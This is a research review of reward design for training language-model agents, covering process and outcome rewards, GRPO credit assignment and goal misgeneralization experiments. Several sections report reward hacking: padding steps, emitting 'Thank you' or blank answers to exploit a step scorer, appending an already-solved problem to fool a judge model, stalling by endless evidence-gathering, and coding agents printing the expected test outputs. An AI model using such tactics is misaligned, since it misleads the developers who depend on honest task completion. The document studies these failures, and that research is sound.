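The minimum suits mathematics because one wrong step usually spoils a solution. When researchers used step scores to choose between answers, they already ranked each answer by its lowest score. Cheng and colleagues noticed that training used the sum of the scores instead, and proposed using the minimum there too. Under their rule, the worst step and all the steps before it receive the worst step's score as credit, because the earlier steps led up to it, and the steps after it receive nothing.

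In practice they use a smooth version of the rule. Before training, they multiply each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores than for high ones, and the weights add up to 1. With their setting, the flawed solution above is worth about 0.10 and the sound one exactly 0.8. They leave the rest of the training program unchanged.

One attempt from training illustrates the difference. It had three steps of thinking about the problem, followed by six steps of solving it, some of them wrong. Training with the sum made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so a model can learn to think about the problem without ever solving it. Training with the minimum made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

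Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues' project, then used it to train three small models on about 8,000 problems. When the reward was based on the sum of the step scores, training of one 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at training step 25. Its average on five mathematics tests fell from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent by training step 80. When the reward was based on the minimum step score, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the average rose to 49.3 per cent. The same model reached 48.3 per cent with an outcome reward alone, but needed about three times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy.

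The best result, 53.3 per cent, came from combining step scores with an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. Nearly all of its lead over the other two methods comes from one of the five tests, where it scored 82.5 per cent and they each scored 60. On the remaining four tests, all three methods average between 45 and 46 per cent. The combination also came first on the two other models, by 2 to 3 points. The evidence that the sum fails is therefore much stronger than the evidence that step scores produce a better final model than outcome reward.

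Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step also has a weakness. An extra step can lower the solution's score but never raise it, so the model isn't rewarded for writing more than it has to. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually began exploiting them, in one case at training step 270. It stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which reads from left to right and so scores a harmless first line without access to what follows. Adding the outcome reward on a tenth of the problems reduced this behaviour, since "Thank you" is never the right answer.

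### Nineteen steps become thirty-nine

Rahman and colleagues found padding even though they didn't add up the scores. In one of their rewards, 60 per cent depended on a judge's verdict on the whole solution and 40 per cent on the share of steps the judge marked correct. Both the reward and the number of steps rose during training. The model solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, after it had learned to spread a simple addition over several steps. This reward led to the lowest test accuracy of the four they tried.

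Adding correct steps can earn a model substantial credit under GRPO even when it barely changes the reward. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds about 0.01 to the reward. When all the attempts at a problem get the same verdict, only the step share differs between them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, which turns this small difference into credit of the usual size.

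Another reward had the opposite effect. It gave each step +1 or −1 and divided the total by the number of steps, so that long solutions wouldn't earn more. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, which earned the full +1 if the judge accepted it.

The judge's assessment of the steps was still useful. In the simplest method, the judge assessed every step before giving a verdict on the solution, and only the verdict counted as reward. On six mathematics tests, models trained this way averaged 47.4 per cent, while models rewarded for matching the known answer averaged 43.9 per cent. On a set of three tests, the same method scored 41.1 per cent, but only 33.5 per cent when the judge gave a verdict without looking at the steps. The judge seems to give better verdicts after going through the steps, and because the steps are not rewarded, the model gains nothing by adding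 more of them.

Even a verdict can be exploited when it comes from a model. Before Rahman and colleagues restricted the answer format, their models learned to attempt the problem and then add a different one they could already solve. The judge model assessed the added problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to almost zero.

### An agent that learns to edit trailers

In mathematics, a solution may have a dozen steps and a single right answer. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared the two kinds of reward on longer work whose quality is partly a matter of taste. They built 797 editing tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. The tasks were of four types:

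- In Content Selection, the agent picks the shots for a stretch of the trailer from a pool.
- In Narrative Sequencing, it puts a shuffled set of shots in order.
- In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends.
- In Fine Cut, it adds dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures, then renders the video.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 716 of the tasks and tested it on the other 81, which came from six films it hadn't seen in training. They trained each version for 50 updates, and for each update the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The outcome reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the finished work. On the first two task types, a program calculated the score by comparing the work with the real trailer. On Fine Cut, a language model judged the work, partly against the real trailer and partly on its own merits.

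For the process reward, a different language model judged each turn three times. It gave +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or an edit that advanced the task, and 0 for routine operations. Errors, false claims to have checked something and persistent repetition got −1. The credit for a turn was

credit = outcome credit + λ × process credit

where the process credit compares the turn's score with the scores for the same turn number in the other attempts. In one version, λ stayed at 0.5 throughout. In another, it was 0.5 until update 20, fell to 0.06 by update 25 and was 0 from update 30, so the last 20 updates used the outcome reward alone.

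| | Untrained | Outcome reward only | With fixed process reward | With decaying process reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Runs stopped by a budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
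| Turns per run | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |

(The figure of 0.46 is worked out from the overall average and the other three scores.)

With the fixed process reward, the agent did worse than with the outcome reward alone on everything except Fine Cut. On Content Selection it did worse than before training. The process reward kept rising during training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent had learned to keep gathering evidence. It looked at more images and made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone. But in 44.1 per cent of runs it ran out of its budget of turns or text before committing to a result, compared with 0.3 per cent under the outcome reward alone.

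Looking at the footage is a sensible subgoal for a video editor, and the judge was right to give credit for it early on. But the agent could earn more credit for each further look even if it never delivered anything. The judge could penalize repetition only if the agent gave exactly the same command and got the same output three turns in a row, so an agent that looked at a slightly different frame each time would have avoided the penalty.

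When the process reward decayed to zero, the agent kept some of these habits and went back to finishing its work. It still looked at 130 images per run, compared with 84 under the outcome reward alone, and reasoned at greater length. Only 6.2 per cent of its runs hit a budget. Decaying the reward resembles the shaping methods that phase out a designer's bonuses during training.

Most of the improvement over the outcome reward came from Fine Cut, where the score rose by about 45 per cent, from 0.201 to 0.293. On the three shorter types, the decaying reward averaged 0.568, close to the outcome reward's 0.559. Fine Cut took the untrained agent 87 turns on average, and the others took between 15 and 22.

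Zhao and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that long runs mix good and bad turns, so a single score for the whole run is a poor measure of each turn. Their judge rated 17 per cent of the untrained agent's Fine Cut turns as good and 36 per cent as bad. On Content Selection, it rated 55 per cent as good and only 9 per cent as bad, so giving every turn the same credit would be wrong less often. However, the same judge also gave the process reward, and Fine Cut differs from the other types in more than length.

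The fixed reward failed badly, in both its scores and its number of unfinished runs. The decaying reward's success is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once and the test included only 26 Fine Cut tasks. They also chose when to start the decay after seeing where the fixed version went wrong, so another task might need a different schedule.

They also tried an even finer signal, and the results show that more detailed feedback doesn't guarantee better learning. They gave extra hints to a frozen copy of the original model and trained the agent to imitate the copy's choice of every token. With the reference answers as hints, the agent scored 0.277, slightly below the untrained model. With suggestions for each turn, it scored 0.044 and its runs became very short.

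### The case for more attempts

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that an outcome reward can be enough even for long tasks. They think earlier researchers turned to process rewards because those researchers let the model make too few attempts at each task.

In GRPO, if all the attempts in a group fail, they all have the same reward and get a credit of 0, so the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if they all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure is

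1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task once in 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 34 per cent in a group of 8 and 81 per cent in a group of 32. A developer who sees no progress with groups of 8 may conclude that the task is too hard for an outcome reward, although a larger group would usually have produced a signal. Small groups can also let one lucky run dominate the update, because a single success in eight attempts receives seven times as much credit as each failure receives blame.

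Partial credit also gives the model something to learn from when every run in a group fails. A program that passes six of ten tests earns more than one that passes five, even though both fail the task. But Pu and colleagues object that a run can make partial progress while heading the wrong way, and that a model trained on a substitute for success will learn to pursue the substitute instead. They reward a run only if it passes every test. They also keep the hardest tasks in the training set, use each batch of runs for a single update, and penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

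AppWorld is a benchmark in which an agent writes programs to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on it this way completed 86.9 per cent of the normal test tasks and 67.6 per cent of the harder ones, topping the public leaderboard in February 2026. That was more than 50 percentage points better than the same model before training. The same principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by 16.6 points.

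These results show that training with outcome rewards doesn't necessarily stall on tasks with dozens of turns. They are weaker evidence on whether step scores would also have helped, because the other systems on the leaderboard used different models and methods. Outcome rewards also require some attempts to succeed. To have an 80 per cent chance of at least one success, a developer needs 32 attempts if one in 20 succeeds, 161 if one in 100 does, and about 1,600 if one in 1,000 does. A model that never succeeds needs some other way to learn the first part of the task.

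Zhao and colleagues used groups of eight, which Pu and colleagues consider too small. But silent groups probably don't explain the weak result on Fine Cut. Its outcome score can take many values between 0 and 1, so two poor edits will usually get slightly different scores and the group will still produce a signal. More attempts per group could still help by averaging out chance differences in which turns appear in the better runs.

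### A process reward that nobody added

In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove that GRPO with an outcome reward already assigns different credit to different steps whenever several attempts begin the same way. They therefore question whether rewarding steps and rewarding only the result are as distinct as they seem.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Two begin with the same step, X, and one of those two gets the right answer. The other three attempts fail. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets a credit of 1.73 and each failed attempt gets −0.58. X appears in one success and one failure, so its total credit is 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15.

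If a developer instead scored X by its success rate of 0.5, the credit would be (0.5 − 0.25)/0.43 = 0.58, where 0.25 is the average. Adding this credit over the two attempts that contain X again gives 1.15. The outcome reward therefore has the same effect on X as a process reward equal to the share of attempts containing X that succeeded. After the two attempts diverge, each gets only the credit for its own result.

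The proof assumes that the algorithm gives every token in the group equal weight and uses each batch for only one update. Sullivan and Koller also found that attempts often share their openings when a small model trains on mathematics problems. However, a step's influence in the hidden process reward grows with the number of attempts that contain it. This can push the model away from the opening of a successful solution if other attempts with the same opening failed. Sullivan and Koller correct for the number of attempts, and report that the model then does better on reasoning tests and trains about twice as fast.

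This kind of process reward is hard to exploit by padding, since it comes entirely from results. An extra step earns more only if the attempts that contain it succeed more often. But it helps little on a long task, because two runs of an editing agent will usually differ within a few turns, and from then on every turn in a run gets the same credit. An explicit process reward could therefore still help on a task like Fine Cut, even though GRPO already contains an implicit one.

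### Milestones for agents that use a screen

Some researchers train agents that operate phones and computers by rewarding a few intermediate states rather than every step. An agent booking a hotel might get one reward for opening the search page and another for entering the right dates. Zhao and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which such agents learned more from signals of progress than from outcome rewards alone.

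In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that generates milestones for each task, keeps them in a memory and revises them during training. During a run, the algorithm compares each step with the milestones and counts a milestone as reached if the step is similar enough to it. They argue that this gives the agent fuller guidance than a reward at the end.

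Milestone rewards are harder to inflate than free-form step scores if each milestone is rewarded only once, because the agent can't add new milestones. However, an agent that finds a quicker route may skip a milestone and lose the reward for it. Revising the list during training can reduce this problem if the new milestones come from better runs.

### Right answers by bad means

An outcome reward can't distinguish a sound solution from one that gets the right answer by luck or by cheating. If two errors in a calculation cancel out, the answer is correct and training makes both errors more likely. A coding agent that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs gets the same reward as one that fixes the bug.

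Pu and colleagues say that a reward for complete success leaves the model no substitute goal to pursue. That holds only if the tests measure everything the developer wants. Otherwise, passing the tests is itself a substitute for the real goal, and a model can learn to pass them in a way nobody intended.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs with both kinds of reward, the model began to write long, highly repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct. The first ones appeared at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. The researchers then tried counting repetitive answers as wrong, but the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed. The step scorer didn't stop the repetition either, because its training data contained no such answers.

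Giving a judge the reference answer can also make it worse at evaluating steps. Rahman and colleagues found that a judge given the answer tended to accept flawed steps if the solution ended correctly, and to reject sound ones if it didn't. Judges trained on that judge's labels were slightly worse at finding errors than judges trained on majority votes made without the answer.

The same researchers tried using step judgments to limit which steps were rewarded or penalised for the outcome. Steps the judge considered correct got credit if the solution succeeded, steps it considered wrong got blame if the solution failed, and all other steps got neither. This produced their best result on the three-test comparison, 44.0 per cent, against 41.1 per cent when every step got credit or blame according to the outcome. The method still needed a penalty for extra steps, because without one, solutions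 grew so long that the judge missed most of the errors and nearly every step in a successful solution got credit again.

Withholding credit is a mild response that suits an arithmetic error, which matters only because it may make the answer wrong. But the developer doesn't want the agent to cheat on a test or delete a user's files, even when doing so would lead to the right result. Avoiding such acts is a goal in its own right, so the true reward should include a penalty for them whether or not the task succeeds.

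## Can an agent rewarded only for the end come to pursue the means?

A coding agent that cheats on its tests exploits a flawed reward, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct one. Suppose a designer wants a robot to open chests and rewards it only for that. The robot must pick up a key to open each chest. Training strengthens whatever the robot did before it earned reward, so it strengthens picking up keys as well as opening chests. The robot may then pursue keys in order to open chests, or for their own sake. As long as every key opens a chest, nobody can tell which by watching it.

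Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied goal misgeneralization experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward expressed. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, which scores well on the reward it trained on, an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on that reward because it is competently doing something else.

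### Wanting something only as a means

An agent that wants keys only to open chests should lose interest in keys once no locked chests are left. It should also avoid getting a key in a way that destroys the chests.

In 2025, some AI safety researchers built a larger argument on this kind of restraint. They imagine a cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. She wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But she first has to go out for cocoa powder, and until the cake is baked, a melted oven or eggs broken in her hurry to leave would matter a great deal. Unlike her goal of baking the cake, her goal of getting cocoa has unstated limits, because she has to get it without spoiling anything else the cake needs.

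The cook faces broader limits if she works in a restaurant and cares only about its long-term success. She doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so she avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that another dish might need. She puts the eggs back where the other cooks will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost any dish, so she leaves them for her colleagues and may even wipe down a counter for them, whereas a cook who cared only about her own cake might take them all.

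The researchers suggest building an AI system whose goals are all of this kind, with no terminal goal. They expect it to avoid interfering with other people's goals and to make its work easy to follow. They compare this to corrigibility, which means letting people correct the system or switch it off.

Max Harms, who writes online as Raelifin, objects that the cooks in the restaurant all share the same end. Two agents who know they share an end will want to coordinate and keep each other informed anyway, so the example doesn't need the idea of an instrumental goal. The researchers admit that the cook might happily inconvenience a taxi driver in another city. They hope that an agent that protects whatever is useful for nearly every goal, such as money, would protect the driver's goals too.

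Another critic replied that such an agent might do nothing, since almost every action gets in the way of somebody's possible goal. A corrigible agent avoids this problem because it serves a particular person. An agent with no terminal goal poses another puzzle. If each of its goals serves another, the goals must form a circle, like those of a game player who kills monsters to gain experience and gains experience to get better at killing monsters.

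These objections count against the proposal to do without terminal goals, but they don't affect the cocoa example. A means is subject to the limits of the plan it belongs to, as long as the agent actually treats it as a means. Only an experiment can show whether training produces such an agent.

### Cutting the link between means and end

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky remarks that people get confused about means and ends mainly when they discuss goals in the abstract. They rarely lose track of their own everyday plans. In his example, a shopper about to drive to the store for chocolate puts his car keys away when he learns that the chocolate is gone.

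An experimenter can turn this observation into a test by removing the link between means and end and checking whether the agent still pursues the means. Psychologists have long used a related test on animals, called devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and give it the lever again. The rat will press less if it was pressing to get the food, but not if it was pressing out of habit. The lever delivers no food during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing it. With an artificial agent, the experimenter gets the same effect by ending training before the test.

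An agent that fails the test hasn't necessarily acquired a new terminal goal. It may be acting out of habit, or it may wrongly believe that the means will still help. The three explanations lead to different expectations about what would change its behaviour:

| Why the agent still goes for the key | What should change its behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| It values keys for their own sake | Nothing it learns about chests, though a more valuable goal could outweigh the keys |
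| The sight of a key sets off a habit | An unfamiliar layout in which the usual moves don't lead to the key, or further training |
| It wrongly believes the key will help | Clear evidence that nothing is left to unlock |

The experimenter also has to break the link between the means and the end in a way the agent can notice. An agent that doesn't know the link is broken still has good reason to pursue the means, as Yudkowsky's shopper did before he heard the news.

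These explanations may not be fully distinct in a neural network, because the network turns an image into an action and need not store beliefs and goals separately. The table is still useful because each explanation suggests a different remedy.

### Twice as many keys as chests

In one experiment by Langosco and colleagues (first posted in 2021), an agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it comes across. Reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up one key. The agent earns reward for every chest it opens and nothing for the keys. A program generates new mazes throughout training, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

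The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, the agent needs every key to open the maximum of 5 chests, so collecting all the keys is part of the best policy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests, 5 of the keys are useless.

The agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The surplus keys added nothing to its total reward, and with discounting the delay lowered its return. If a chest is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, for example, a 20-step detour reduces the present value of the last chest to 0.82. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach them while chests stayed shut.

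Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In training, that strategy earns almost as much reward as the intended one. They expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent reaches it more often. Keys meet this condition because the agent comes across a key before it can open any chest. They compare this to evolved desires, such as people's interest in rich food.

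The agent's pursuit of keys on the display is a clue to what it learned. An agent that valued having keys would chase keys it already had only if it mistook their pictures on the display for keys in the maze. A habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key explains the behaviour more simply, though the habit would have to be flexible, because the agent also has to find its way through mazes it has never seen.

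A wrong belief could also explain the surplus keys. In every training maze, one more key let the agent open one more chest, so it may have come to believe that more keys always help. To find out that it had enough, it would have had to compare the keys it held with the chests left, which training never required.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to vary the test, for instance by removing all the chests or placing a key much further away than the last chest. If an agent crossed an otherwise empty maze to reach a key, its behavior would be harder to explain as a mistake.

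### One agent with two different goals

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The agent consists of a critic, which estimates the value of each situation, and an actor, which chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. If it had been seeking the situations the critic rated highly, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

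The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although the reward was for the coin. What the agent wants therefore depends on which part we examine, and what the actor learned looks more like a habit than a goal. Langosco and colleagues didn't report the same analysis for the agent that collected keys, so we don't know whether its critic valued them.

They also propose a formal way to tell competent pursuit of the wrong goal from plain incompetence. For any run, they calculate how probable it would be for an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. They compare this with how probable it would be for a fixed rule of behaviour, averaged over many possible rules. If the first number is larger and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal:

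P(run | an agent with some goal) > P(run | some fixed rule)

In a test on a small grid, one policy walked reliably to where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another policy got stuck when it started from a new position, and its probability was 0.07. The calculation becomes impractical in larger environments. It also can't distinguish a new goal from a wrong belief, because an agent that thinks the goal is still in its old place will walk there just as directly as one that values the place itself.

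### Training on mazes with spare keys

An obvious remedy is to include some mazes with spare keys in training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But to do this on purpose, a designer has to guess what the agent might mistake for the goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a method that doesn't require this guess. They built their own version of the key task, in which a mouse moves through a maze. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most 3 chests in either kind of maze, but 7 of the keys in the second kind are useless.

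Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and mazes with spare keys make up 1 per cent of the mix. An agent that earned nothing in those mazes would lose at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, the resulting agent may pursue keys for their own sake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of such mazes is no larger than the error that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the wrong goal counts as good enough. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

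The alternative uses regret, measured here as the agent's shortfall from the best return possible in a maze. An "adversary", a second part of the training program, looks for the mazes where the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on those. The aim is a policy whose worst regret is as small as possible:

minimize, over policies, the highest average regret that any mix of mazes can produce

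If an agent wastes time on spare keys, the adversary will pick mazes full of them, even if such mazes were rare at first. A policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret therefore loses at most ε after training, whatever mix of mazes it meets.

In the experiments, agents with ordinary training collected too many keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes had keys to spare. They still scored well by the substitute goal in these mazes, so they weren't simply incompetent. In a simpler task, a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1 per cent of levels was enough to prevent the similar error.

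The strongest adversary stored mazes with high regret and edited them slightly to produce similar ones. In one condition, the researchers gave it a program that works out the best possible return in each maze, so it could calculate regret exactly. Under this condition, its agents generalized well in all three tasks the researchers tried, even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the two goals.

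Nobody has such a program for a realistic task, so the researchers also tried using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze as an estimate of the best possible return. On keys and chests, the same adversary with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a maze has 3 chests and the agent has never opened more than one. The estimated best result is then one chest, so an agent that opens one seems to have no regret, although it missed two. High returns are hard to reach by chance when chests are rare, so the estimate fails in the mazes that matter most. With this estimate, the adversary didn't choose mazes with spare keys any more often than they appeared in the original mix.

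The method also needs mazes that separate the two goals. The adversary can create them itself if its edits can turn one kind of maze into the other, and the researchers found that it could then prevent the problem even when the original mix contained no such mazes. The reward must also be correct in these unusual mazes, where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake.

The results show that more informative training can prevent the unwanted behaviour from developing, but they are weaker evidence about which goal the successful agents pursue. An agent that stops at the right number of keys may be collecting them only as a means to open chests, or it may have learned a better rule, such as collecting only as many keys as there are chests. Telling these apart would require another change to the environment, such as a chest that opens without a key.

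### A language model and a useless key

A language model can treat a key in a maze as worth having even if it has never trained on such a maze. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a maze written as text. They told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole maze before choosing each move.

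In one set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and nearly 99 per cent of its moves were optimal. In a second set, the researchers removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

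A third set of mazes offered two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key (71.4 per cent against 75.5), but with about 100 pairs of runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Taking the key did not lengthen the trip, so even an agent that does not pursue keys for their own sake might take it as a precaution.

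Removing the door is a devaluation test, and the model passed it in 83 per cent of runs. If it valued keys for their own sake, it usually didn't value them enough to make a detour. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it went for the key in the other runs because of an association from its general training, since keys often mean progress in games, and that would be closer to a habit than to a goal.

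The prompt could also explain why the model went for the key. Its instructions were that the model needed the key to open the door and should fetch it first if a door was in the way, and it included an example maze with both. If the model misread the maze, or expected a door where there was none, going for the key would have been sensible.

Some evidence suggests that this model misreads mazes. In a separate experiment without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. This picture was coarse, and least reliable about walls. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. They didn't report this comparison for the mazes with keys, so a wrong belief remains possible there. Since the model writes out some reasoning before each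 move, reading it in the 17 runs would be an easy way to check.

The experiment also differs from the one with chests in that nobody rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for reaching the goal square, so its interest in the key didn't come from reward on this task. The model is far from the strongest available. Arghal and colleagues tried a more capable one, GPT-5.1-Thinking, but only in mazes with hidden squares, where it kept doubling back and heading for known dead ends. Those failures show poor navigation and aren't evidence about its interest in useless objects.

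### Why a means might outlast its use

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) tries to explain why AI systems adopt means that nobody asked for, starting from Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If someone wants a house, bricks and beams become necessary, though they don't make a house inevitable. An AI system is an artefact in Aristotle's sense, because its ends come from the people who design, train and use it. Once they give it an end, certain means become necessary in its environment, even if nobody listed them.

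Fourie also allows for accidents. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a system may behave in an unplanned way because of how its training combines with an unforeseen situation. Since designers can't remove necessity or foresee every accident, Fourie concludes that they should manage instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them. For example, they could shorten the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need to acquire resources.

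Hypothetical necessity explains why the agent in the maze picks up the keys it needs, but not why it picks up surplus ones, because a means is necessary only while the end requires it. The surplus keys have to count as an accident, which happened because the agent trained where keys were scarce and then met a maze where they were plentiful. Designers have more power over such an accident than Fourie suggests, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues could prevent it in simulation without knowing beforehand which substitute goal the agent would adopt.

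Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward shapes an agent without becoming the agent's goal. In training, reward is a number in the calculation that adjusts the network, and the network needn't represent it. On this view, an agent can keep pursuing a means that no longer serves its end. The agent learned to approach keys because doing so came before reward, and once training stops, nothing weakens what it learned. The view fits the CoinRun agent, whose actor ran past both the coin's usual place and the wall that its critic valued. It also explains why extra mazes help, since in those mazes collecting spare keys is followed by a smaller return. But many other things, such as turning corners, also come before reward. Without some account of which of these an agent will come to pursue, the view can't predict that it will pursue keys.

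Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts that minds contain two separate kinds of goal. He compares goals to genes. A plant's genes for chlorophyll came early, so many later genes depend on them, and evolution can hardly replace them without breaking the rest. This can make it look as if evolution was trying to preserve them. Ngo thinks people's values develop in a similar way. People begin with a few early values and find strategies to serve them. Those strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies, until some are as hard to replace as the values they once served.

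Critics pointed out that many people work at a job for years without coming to love it, while others love an activity the first time they try it. One critic added that a person who eats spinach only for her health will stop if she learns that it isn't healthy, while someone who likes the taste will keep eating it. The devaluation test detects this difference, which is real even if many goals lie somewhere in between.

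*managed vs unmanaged agency*, a forum post in reply to Ngo, suggests that goals differ in how closely the rest of the mind manages them. Similarly, a company can usually dismiss employees who no longer help, but some become so established that they are hard to remove. Dayan and Hinton's hierarchical agent was designed to manage subgoals closely, because a sub-manager pursued a subgoal only while the order was in effect. The agent in the key maze was not designed this way, and its training never gave it a reason to stop collecting keys.

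Ngo's account implies a prediction that the experiments with keys haven't tested. If strategies become harder to change as other strategies come to depend on them, an agent that encounters mazes with spare keys early in training should stop pursuing useless keys more easily than one that encounters the same number of such mazes late. Turner's claim alone gives no particular reason to expect that difference.

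## What goal can be read off a reward signal?

Whether an agent has succeeded depends on the goal an observer judges it by. That goal could be the reward as written, what the designer intended, or the states the agent actually pursues. The boat that circled in a lagoon succeeded if judged by its reward, which was the game's score, or by what it pursued, but not if judged by what its designers intended. The agent that went after surplus keys fully succeeded only if judged by what it pursued.

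An agent that hacks its reward has succeeded according to the reward as written. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that such an agent often optimizes the objective exactly as its designers specified it. In some cases the reward is flawed, as it was for the boat, and the designers have to change what earns reward. In others the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a wall the agent can slip through, and the designers have to fix it. There is no sharp boundary between these cases because the reward and the environment together define the task.

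### Two senses of "goal"

A goal can be a target state (a state of the world the agent acts to bring about) or a success metric (a measure of how well things went). For the agent in the maze, having keys was a target state, and the reward for opening chests was the success metric in training. An agent usually acquires its target states by learning to raise a success metric, but after training stops it may keep pursuing those states even if they no longer raise the metric.

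In an agent that plans, terminal and instrumental goals are both target states. For example, a mathematician who wants to prove a conjecture may first have to read up on another field. A fruit fly can also learn from rewards, but it probably has no plan in which one state is a means to another, so the distinction between the two kinds of goal may not apply to it.

A success metric also depends on whose goals it measures. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) distinguish an agent's own goals from the goals a designer has for it. The designer may observe more than the agent. For example, if she can taste the milk and the robot can't, the robot can't tell from its own observations whether it has done what she wanted.

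### What a reward of 7 means

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They compare a reward function to a sentence, which has a form and a meaning. The numbers are the form, and the meaning is a preference among policies, which the numbers rank by determining each policy's return. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, so a 7 in one reward function can mean the same as a 14 in another.

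Two reward functions can treat a subgoal differently and still specify the same goal. Suppose an agent receives 10 points for reaching an exit, without discounting. The designer then adds 4 points when the agent enters a checkpoint and subtracts them when it leaves or when the run ends there. This bonus is potential-based, so every policy has the same return as before. The reward function now includes 4 points for the checkpoint, but the agent has no more reason to go there. If the agent could keep the 4 points, the ranking of policies would change.

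In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out that the task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into a fire from one that never leaves the start. They therefore let a designer rank whole runs, failures as well as successes. She could, for example, accept both a run that reaches the goal safely in under thirty steps and one that reaches only the subgoal in under twenty. On this view, deciding whether a subgoal counts means deciding where to rank the runs that reach it and get no further.

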